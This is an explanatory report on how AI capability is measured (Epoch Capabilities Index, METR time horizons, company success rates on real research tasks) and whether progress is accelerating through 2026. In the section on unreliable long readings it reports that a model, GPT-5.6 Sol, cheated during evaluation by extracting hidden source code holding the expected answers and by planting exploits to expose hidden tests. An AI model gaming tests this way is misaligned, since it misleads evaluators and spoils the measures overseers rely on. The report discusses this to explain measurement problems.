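# The direction and speed of AI progress: what is settled, and how to reason about acceleration over the next decade

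## What do direction, speed and acceleration mean for AI capability?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things for which people need intelligence, such as translating a letter, proving a theorem or repairing a faulty program. Most systems in the current debate are large language models, which companies train on huge amounts of text and other data. These models answer questions, write code and operate other software. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their rivals release new ones every few months, and the best of these have usually outperformed all earlier models.

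Whether AI systems will keep becoming more capable is a separate question from how fast they will do so. People often confuse the two, so someone who doubts a forecast for 2028 sounds like someone who thinks progress is over. In this report, capability means what a system can do when someone tests it, and the frontier means the most capable systems that exist at a given date.

### Level, speed and acceleration

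Suppose that a single index tracked the frontier, and that it stood at 100 today. The reading on any given day is the level. The speed is how much the reading rises in a year, and acceleration is a rise in the speed itself. Here are four ways the next two years could go:

| | Today | After one year | After two years | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 100 | 115 | 130 | 15, then 15 |
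| Acceleration | 100 | 115 | 145 | 15, then 30 |
| Slowdown | 100 | 115 | 120 | 15, then 5 |
| Stall | 100 | 115 | 115 | 15, then 0 |

If an index of AI capability rises from 115 to 120 after larger gains, progress is slowing, but the best systems are still getting better. People can easily mistake "AI progress is slowing" for a claim that those systems have stopped improving.

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same division in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper of the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries). They describe futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and judge the evidence too weak to exclude any of them. The frontier rises in all but the first, so much of the difference between these futures is in speed.

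Two readings of AI capability are enough to estimate its speed, but estimating acceleration takes at least three, and many more if the readings are noisy. Anthropic's Mythos model followed soon after two other strong releases and felt like an acceleration. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks it might be one, but it is a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) could also explain it.

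*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, tests for acceleration more systematically. It fits several curves to the past record, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which grows ever steeper, and compares how well each predicts data left out of the fitting. An earlier method looked for a single breakpoint where the slope changes, but Epoch AI notes that real accelerations might be more continuous.

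### Why the frontier hardly ever falls

The frontier is a running maximum, meaning the best result so far. If five successive models score 120, 131, 126, 129 and 134, the frontier is 120, 131, 131, 131 and then 134. The two weaker models appear only as a flat stretch in the curve. The frontier can fall only if the best systems cease to exist or the index's maintainers revise their numbers.

A rising record is therefore weaker evidence of progress than it looks. If developers had stopped learning anything, and each new model's score were a random draw from the same distribution, the *n*th model would still set a record with probability 1/*n*. We should then expect 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about five, records among the first hundred models. AI development does not work like this, but the example shows that the size and regularity of the gains are much stronger evidence of progress than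 the mere fact that new records are set.

Asking whether the direction is settled therefore means asking whether the best result so far will keep rising. Saying yes is a weak claim, since even a gain of one point in ten years would satisfy it. Predicting a complete stall is a stronger claim, because it would require that no developer anywhere build a better system for years.

The timing of releases can also distort the apparent speed. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes a hypothetical in which every laboratory except Anthropic gives up, while Anthropic holds one much stronger model in reserve. Anthropic could release that model all at once or reach the same level through a hundred small upgrades over the same months. On a scale that counts new top-ranked models, the single release would look like a slowdown and the hundred upgrades like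 an unprecedented burst, though the end point is identical. A scale that measures the size of each step avoids the worst of this distortion, but it still can't include a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

### How researchers measure capability

The basic tool for measuring AI capability is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is typically the percentage of tasks solved, so it can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Hobbs and colleagues recount that on one set of PhD-level science questions, AI systems went from slightly better than chance in 2023 to better than human experts by 2025. After that, the test can measure little further improvement. When scores level off just under 100%, the test has run out of hard questions, and the systems may still be improving as fast as before.

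Benchmarks have other weaknesses. Test questions can leak into a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to a popular test. Most tests favour short, clearly specified tasks with answers a computer can check. More fundamentally, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that a total score depends on the benchmark as well as the system, so it does not estimate what the system can do.

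The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round the ceiling. It uses a technique from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of component benchmarks as 41. Because many models have taken several of them, a statistical procedure can work out which tests are harder and place all the models on one scale. The underlying paper is *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and the core of the current version, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is a single equation:

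expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates models near its own level. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, with ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI, so the same improvement in capability can raise scores much more on one test than on the other.

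Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (an Anthropic model) at 130 and GPT-5 (an OpenAI model) at 150, and places other models relative to these two. Epoch AI says that a value means nothing in isolation, but that differences between models and changes in the slope over time are meaningful. A model's value can also shift slightly when new results come in, even if its own scores have not changed.

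METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the length of tasks instead, in a measure called the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the system's success rate to the time people took. The success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50% success, and the 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it passes through 80%.

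The chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^α), where *h* is the 50% horizon and α is again a slope. Setting this to 80% gives *t* = *h* / 4^(1/α). If α were 1, a system with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of two hours. METR (2026) warns against treating the two horizons as fully independent estimates because both come from the same curve.

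A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can do, expressed as the time they take people. It is not how long the system can work unattended, and systems usually finish much sooner than people do. A system with a two-hour horizon may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

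The estimates are also imprecise. In January 2026 METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. METR also says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Horizons at 99% reliability cannot yet be measured, because that would require around 300 very diverse tasks in each band of task length, almost none of them faulty.

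### Straight lines and curves

On an ordinary linear scale, each equal step adds the same amount, so 1, 2, 3 and 4 are evenly spaced. On a logarithmic scale, each equal step multiplies by the same amount, so 1, 2, 4 and 8 are evenly spaced. A straight upward line on a logarithmic chart therefore shows exponential growth, in which a quantity always takes the same time to double (its doubling time).

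The same progress can look steady or accelerating depending on the scale used to measure it. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 15 points a year means three doublings, or an eightfold rise. A frontier system's horizon of one hour would grow to 8 hours after one year and 64 after two. The index would gain 15 points each year, which looks steady, while the horizon would gain 7 hours in the first year and 56 in the second, which looks like a sharp acceleration.

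*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* uses two Anthropic models to show how hard it is to choose a unit for capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, that single update would have been a bigger advance than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe. The essay suggests that the exponential growth in horizons may largely come from the people and tasks involved, because the time a person needs rises steeply as a task gets harder for them. Steady gains in ability would then produce exponential gains in horizon.

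Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can take on tasks twice as long may well be worth roughly twice as much to them. That claim is about usefulness, and it would need its own evidence.

The index has the same problem. Epoch AI says its scale is linear, so in theory a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. The essay argues that this evenness comes from the assumed shape of the equation. For example, the equation counts going from 27% to 50% on any benchmark as one unit and going from 27% to 88% as three. Other curves could fit the data about as well and would space the models somewhat differently. The objection seems right, but it leaves the order of the models largely intact, so it has little effect on claims about direction. It affects claims about acceleration more, and those claims mean little until somebody names the measure. For a time horizon,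 the stricter test is whether the doubling time is getting shorter, since the gain in hours will grow every year under any exponential.

### One number, many abilities

Any single index of AI capability averages abilities that differ greatly. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2025. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers the same international review, reports that general-purpose systems failed at tasks as simple as counting objects. Researchers call this uneven performance "jagged".

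METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure beyond software. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the systems perceived the screen poorly. A system with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on these tasks. METR also found that AI agents did worse on "messier" tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. So a system can be superhuman at mathematics and still do badly at a long, messy project that depends on other people and unwritten knowledge.

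Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two tests rank the models in exactly the same order. The median was 0.79 for tests of the same kind and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one.

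Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one common factor accounts for about half of the variation in benchmark scores. A second, much weaker factor separates models that are good at multi-step computer tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models cluster at one end of this second factor, hence the title.

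It is an open question why there is a common factor. One deep ability may improve all the others, or the abilities may be separate and developers may be paying to improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case, but if the abilities are separate, broad progress will last only as long as somebody funds each part of it. The second factor is slight evidence that the abilities are separate, though Epoch AI does not regard it as strong.

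### Capability, use and economic effect

Capability is also distinct from diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, and from economic effect, and the three can move at different speeds. In the OECD paper's scenario of stalled progress, the frontier hardly changes up to 2030, while firms keep building applications for existing systems. The frontier can also advance for a time before many people change how they work.

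METR points out that doubling an AI system's time horizon does not double the degree of automation. A system that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take more human labour to fix. METR also notes that some tasks are worth handing over only at success rates of 98% or more, far above the 50% used for its headline figure.

Many forecasts concern a milestone rather than a score. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or beats people at nearly all mental work, but definitions vary widely. Some people would apply the term to a system that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is stricter because it includes physical tasks and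 requires machines to cost less than workers.

Other milestones are narrower. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, distinguishes two that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" could take over AI research, while a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" could automate all white-collar work. A forecaster who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher within a few years may not disagree with one who expects HLMI decades later, because they are forecasting different milestones.

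## How fast has AI capability risen, and has the rise sped up?

Since March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 40 points, twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models used to set the index's scale.

| Frontier model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
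| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

These are Epoch AI's figures, and they shift slightly between editions. A later table has o1 at 142.7, and GPT-6 Astra stood at 167 on its launch but at 166 in Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Two newer models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top places, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

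Dividing each gain by the time between releases gives about 9.5 points a year from GPT-4 to o1, 11.5 from o1 to GPT-5 and 15 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Each rate depends on just two models, so the apparent smooth acceleration is uncertain. If o1 scored above the trend when it came out, progress will look too fast before it and too slow after it. Because o1 and GPT-5 came out eight months apart, an error of one point in either score changes the rate between them by 1.5 points a year.

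Epoch AI avoids some of this by fitting trends to many models. Using data up to December 2025, it found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. That puts the earlier rate at about 8 points a year. At that rate, the gain from o1 to GPT-6 Astra would have taken three years instead of 21 months.

Since then the speed has hardly changed. Epoch AI later estimated, from data up to September 2026, that the index had risen 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. The higher figure is weak evidence of a second acceleration, since it comes from a different version of the index and covers a much shorter period.

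Recent gains were uneven across fields. Jaeho Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the index but scored 164 on software engineering, below the 167 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Part of the recent rise in the overall frontier therefore came from mathematics, and a software-specific series would be more useful to someone who cares mainly about software.

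### The time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon has risen from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. These rounded figures come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The horizon doubled about 7.5 times in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, or roughly once every four and a half months.

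METR (2026) fitted the trend more carefully in January, when it introduced a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling time depends heavily on where the fit begins:

| Models included in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 17-fold |

The periods overlap, so all three estimates include the recent fast years, and progress before 2024 must have been slower than the 196-day figure suggests. The ECI also shows progress speeding up. If five index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, 8 points a year implies a doubling every seven and a half months, and 15 points a year implies one every four months.

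How much the trend sped up is less certain, because METR changed the tasks as well as adding newer models. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes with its first set of tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes with the January set. The change of tasks alone therefore added almost two-thirds of a doubling, or about two months of progress at the 89-day pace. METR also did not rerun its oldest models on the new tasks, so its long-run trend joins old estimates for those models to new estimates for later ones. METR acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks it includes.

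These estimates can change a lot within months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at Redwood Research, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days for the longer record. Five months later, METR's estimate for the whole period since 2024 was 89 days. Some of the difference comes from strong models released in the autumn, and some from the new tasks.

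In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling problem, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6, for example, fell from about 14 hours to about 12. The correction matters for individual models but has very little effect on the trend. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and over nearly two years of data it would lengthen an 89-day doubling time to about 93 days.

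### Why the long readings are unreliable

METR estimates the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, so it needs some tasks that the system usually completes and some that it usually fails. The set has few tasks left that the strongest models fail. The longest task in the set is 30 hours, according to Todd. Only 31 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had measured how long people took on just five of them. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

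The effect is visible in the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Timothy B. Lee notes. The model's headline figure was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released two months earlier, and this did much to create an impression of acceleration. But the interval includes values below the old trend as well as values far above it. METR later reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful Anthropic model announced in April 2026, but a lower bound can't support an estimate of speed.

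Cheating is a second obstacle. METR (2026) tried in June to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model broke the rules. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in another it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. Counting these runs as successes rather than failures gives a higher horizon, and neither figure clearly measures ability.

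In November 2026, METR released a harder set of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. In a third-hand account, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

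If those numbers are right, they suggest that growth has continued at about the same fast pace. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, slightly longer than January's figure of 89 days. The increase from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or about one every four months. The two measurements used different sets of tasks, so this is only a rough check, but it doesn't suggest that the doubling time has shortened since 2024 and 2025.

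### How to test for a change of slope

The simplest hypothesis is that progress follows one straight line on the ECI, or on a logarithmic chart of time horizons. The alternative is two lines that meet at a break date, with a steeper slope after it. Two lines always fit at least as well as one because they have more parameters, so a test for acceleration has to measure whether the improvement in fit is larger than chance would produce. It can do this by penalising the extra parameters or, as Epoch AI does, by checking the fit against data left out of the fitting.

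The number of models after the break matters a great deal, and so does the time they span. The standard error of a fitted slope, meaning its typical error from noise alone, is

standard error = σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where σ is the typical scatter of models around the line, tᵢ is the release date of each model and t̄ is the average date. Suppose that models scatter by 2 index points and that a new one appears every two months. With twelve models, covering about two years, the standard error is 1 point a year. With three models, covering four months, it is 8.5 points a year. If the true speed were still 15 points a year, a fitted slope of 30 would be surprising in the first case and unremarkable in the second.

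Choosing the break date after looking at the chart makes it even easier to mistake noise for a real break. Noise always produces some stretch that is steeper than the rest, and an analyst who tries every possible date will find it. The test then has to account for the search, for instance by running the same search on many simulated records with no real break and measuring how large a "break" it finds. The April 2024 break is fairly secure against this error because more than two years of later models have kept to the faster pace.

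### The Mythos example

Claude Mythos Preview shows how much can depend on one date. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, called AECI, which also covers unreleased models. Until April 2026 its models lay close to a straight line on this index, and then Mythos came out well above it. Anthropic estimated the change in slope for more than one assumed break:

| Assumed break | Slope before | Slope after | Speed-up |
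|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

Both rows have nearly the same slope before the break, and the two estimates imply about the same total rise. A slope of 28.8 points a year over the four and a half months from Opus 4.5 to Mythos gives about 11 points, and so does 67.4 points a year over the two months from Opus 4.6. The larger multiple comes from spreading that rise over a shorter period.

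The two multiples lead to very different forecasts. Suppose the time horizon had been doubling every three months and its growth then sped up in proportion. The doubling time would fall to 1.6 months with the first multiple and 0.7 months with the second. After a year, the horizon would be about 170 times longer in the first case and more than 100,000 times longer in the second. If a dispute over which of two models came just before the change can alter a forecast this much, there is too little data after the change to extrapolate.

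The public index didn't clearly confirm the jump. According to Todd, outside estimates put Mythos on the ECI's existing trend, while on Anthropic's index it represented about six months of progress in two months. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding tasks and more agentic tasks, in which a system takes many steps on its own, whereas the ECI depends more on mathematics at the high end. He also reports a claim that Anthropic's numbers were slightly too high because it had fixed its scale to a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Epoch AI did. A reader of Todd's essay pointed out that the outside estimates were converted from Anthropic's scores, so they were not an independent test.

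Todd said in advance that the 80% time horizon would be a helpful measure. He expected it to be about six hours if Mythos had advanced as much as Anthropic's index implied. It was about four hours on METR's chart, according to the writer Ramez Naam (*The Real World vs the Graphs*). That is less than six hours but about four times Todd's figure of one hour for Opus 4.6, so it is evidence of a real jump in software ability but doesn't show that the slope had changed.

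A jump and a change of slope are different things. After a one-off jump the frontier is higher but goes on rising at its old speed, while a steeper slope adds to the lead every month. It takes several later models to tell them apart. The next one, Opus 4.7, landed on the old trend line, though as a weaker model than Mythos it could not lower the frontier. In November METR examined Anthropic's unreleased models and estimated that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

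Even with these later models, the answer depends on which curve is fitted to the data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) concedes that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and no other change, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with other trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data quite well. Anthropic is still accelerating under this fit, but by less, because the jump accounts for part of the rise.

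### Measurements on real work

Benchmarks and time horizons use tasks prepared for testing. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists ways in which METR's tasks differ from ordinary work, most of which METR acknowledges. A computer can score all of them, none involves other agents, few require using a scarce resource sparingly, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin also objects that METR's estimates of how long the tasks take humans come from a small and biased sample. These points mainly affect what the horizon means in hours. They affect the growth rate only if the distortion changes over time, which data from inside AI companies can help check.

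OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) looked at tasks that the company's researchers had given to coding agents (AI systems that write and run software). An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several bands of task length. But a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

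The second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in November, reported how often agents finished tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. Success rates also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the software that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

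Google published a similar chart of success rates when it announced its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart covers a single period, so it can show how capable Google's systems are at this work but not how fast they are improving.

Naam argues that these numbers undermine the benchmark trends. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for tool failures. Converting ECI scores into time horizons gives about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times longer, and about six hours for Google, 41 times longer. Naam also finds that the gap is widening. From June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's trend.

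### A constant gap would only mean a delay

If a system's time horizon on real tasks is always 33 times shorter than on benchmark tasks, then both horizons double at the same rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, real work would lag the benchmark by about 20 months. That lag would significantly change any forecast that gives a date, but it isn't evidence of slow progress. Naam accepts this reasoning and notes that even a hundredfold gap amounts to only seven doublings, which is why so much of his case depends on the gap growing.

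Part of the gap may come from whose working time is used as the human baseline. METR's benchmark times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the code can be much faster. Naam reports an estimated difference of up to tenfold. A tenfold difference would shrink the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps to about 3-fold and 4-fold, a lag of less than nine months at a four-month doubling time. But ten is the upper end of the estimate, so some gap probably remains. OpenAI's times are estimated by an AI classifier, and nobody has shown that it estimates a researcher's time the same way METR does.

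The choice of 80% has a large effect too. A rough calculation with the equation that METR uses for its horizons makes this plain. Take the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours, and fit the curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
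| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

The same four percentages give quick growth at one threshold and very slow growth at the other because success rose more on the longer tasks, from 13% to 35%, than a parallel shift of the curve would predict. This made the fitted curve flatter, so it reaches 80% only at very short tasks.

The 80% figure in this calculation is also fragile, because both bands lie far above 16 minutes. If the October success rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the fitted 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, so a slightly worse result would have produced a much longer horizon. OpenAI's charts have more than these two bands, so Naam's estimate should be steadier. Still, a slowdown that largely disappears when the success threshold is 50% instead of 80% is weak evidence that AI improves slowly at real work.

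At the 50% threshold, the gap may be widening slightly. A doubling time of five months is longer than the benchmark trend's 3.6 to 4 months, and over seven months that difference would widen the gap by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. Uncertainty in the fit could easily explain this difference.

### Harder tasks for better models

People may also give harder work to better systems. A researcher who has learned that an agent can fix a simple fault will next ask it to fix a subtle one, so the success rate can stay flat while the agent improves. In a September post, OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often, which supports the first point. According to iXBT, the company cautioned in November that its success rates depend on this changing mix of tasks as well as on the models.

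Comparing tasks of similar length, such as four-hour tasks in March and October, removes some of the problem, but the mix of task types can still change. Based on OpenAI's figures for different kinds of work, if a fifth of all tasks moved from monitoring training runs to writing serving code, the overall success rate would drop by about 11 percentage points with no change in the agents.

The bias could also run the other way. Researchers learn which tasks agents do badly and may stop assigning them, which would raise the success rate without any gain in capability. So the reply is a good reason to doubt the measured speed, which could be too low or too high, but it doesn't show that the true speed matches the benchmark trend.

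The gap between benchmark scores and usefulness could plausibly widen because of how developers train models. They rely partly on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and most benchmark tasks are of that kind. It is much harder to train a model this way to choose a research direction well. If gains on checkable tasks carry over only partly to other work, benchmark scores will keep rising faster than usefulness.

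The newest tests of judgment are consistent with this account but don't measure it. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models in November to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong gave six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. These results give some indication of the level of AI capability but not yet of how fast it is rising, because a test that every model fails can't show improvement.

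OpenAI and Google could settle much of this with records they probably already have. They could run their March and October models on the same archived tasks, which would remove the effect of changes in the mix of tasks. If they published monthly success rates for each kind of work, others could hold the mix constant. They could also time their own researchers on a random sample of tasks to show how much of the gap comes from the difference between specialists and general programmers. The present data show that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that an agent can do reliably, but they don't show whether the real horizon is growing at the benchmark's pace or at a fraction of it.

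### Which measures show acceleration

| Measure | Reading |
|---|---|
| ECI, before and after April 2024 | Acceleration, from about 8 to about 15 points a year |
| ECI since 2024 | Steady, at 14 to 16 points a year |
| METR's doubling time, before and after 2024 | Acceleration, by an amount that depends on the tasks |
| METR's doubling time since 2024 | Probably steady, at three to four months |
| AECI since October 2025 | Acceleration at one company, with a wide interval |
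| Horizons above 16 hours on METR's January tasks | Unreadable |
| Success on real research tasks | Rising, but too short and too mixed a record to show a change of speed |

The steady ECI and the faster AECI can both be right. Todd notes that Anthropic used to trail the frontier on the ECI, and a company that is catching up improves faster than the frontier. If the frontier gains 15 points in a year and a company that started 8 points behind draws level, the company's best model has gained 23 points, about one and a half times as much, even if the field as a whole has not accelerated. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up.

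The coming year should distinguish between the two explanations, because a company can't keep catching up once it is in front, and unreleased models reach the public index only after a delay. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. If the frontier rises by a steady 15 points a year, it will reach about 181 by September 2027. If the whole frontier moves at the pace METR found inside Anthropic, roughly 29 points a year, it will be near 195. The two indices are not quite on the same scale, but the 14-point gap is far larger than Epoch AI's score revisions, which have been a point or less.

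## Could AI capability stop rising, or fall?

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file, the right software and suitable chips can run it. A company can therefore keep the capability it has reached for as long as it keeps the weights, even if its research stops. The frontier would fall only if every copy of the best models disappeared, and copies cost very little to make. Published methods also survive, and chips keep working after the company that bought them runs out of money.

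Open-weight models are the hardest to lose because anyone can download them. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Brussels think tank CFG, includes one in which outsiders strip the safeguards from such a model. Governments respond by banning the release of powerful new open-weight models, but nobody can recall the copies already online.

The argument is weaker for the best models, because a few companies hold the only copies and much of the know-how. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that when METR studied Anthropic's rate of progress in autumn 2026, Anthropic kept most of the evidence METR had found most informative out of the public version. It did so partly because the details could help others go faster. If such a company collapsed and its weights vanished, its rivals would have to rediscover some of its methods.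 That would probably take months rather than decades, since the leading American companies are rarely far apart.

People can lose access to a model that still exists. Developers retire old models and hold back new ones. In August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it planned to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought and has since renamed Grok Build. OpenAI dropped the plan in December (*OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026). If it had gone ahead, the tool's users might have felt that AI had got worse, even though the models would have been as capable as before.

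Keeping a model is also much easier than improving on it. If every developer stopped work tomorrow, AI capability would stall at its current level. The stored models might even become less useful as their knowledge of the world went out of date. So the ease of copying models is a good reason to expect that capability won't fall, but not that it will rise.

### Have current methods reached their limits?

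Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that large language models can't learn how the physical world works, or how to plan in it, by predicting text. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks do badly on problems unlike those in their training data, and that adding data and compute hides this weakness without removing it. If they are right, progress could stop once the training data covers most of what people have written down, and going further would require systems that learn much more from much less data.

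Hobbs and colleagues find the evidence on this mixed. Some studies of models' internal workings found that models form abstract concepts and use them to make predictions, which is more than memorisation. Other studies found that models still fail at systematic reasoning on problems beyond their training data.

Even if current methods have a ceiling, it may be well above what today's best models can do. Someone can believe that language models will never match human intelligence and still expect them to improve for another ten years. LeCun also favours other methods, so his view allows for AI to keep improving through those. His disagreement with the large AI companies is mainly about which methods will work.

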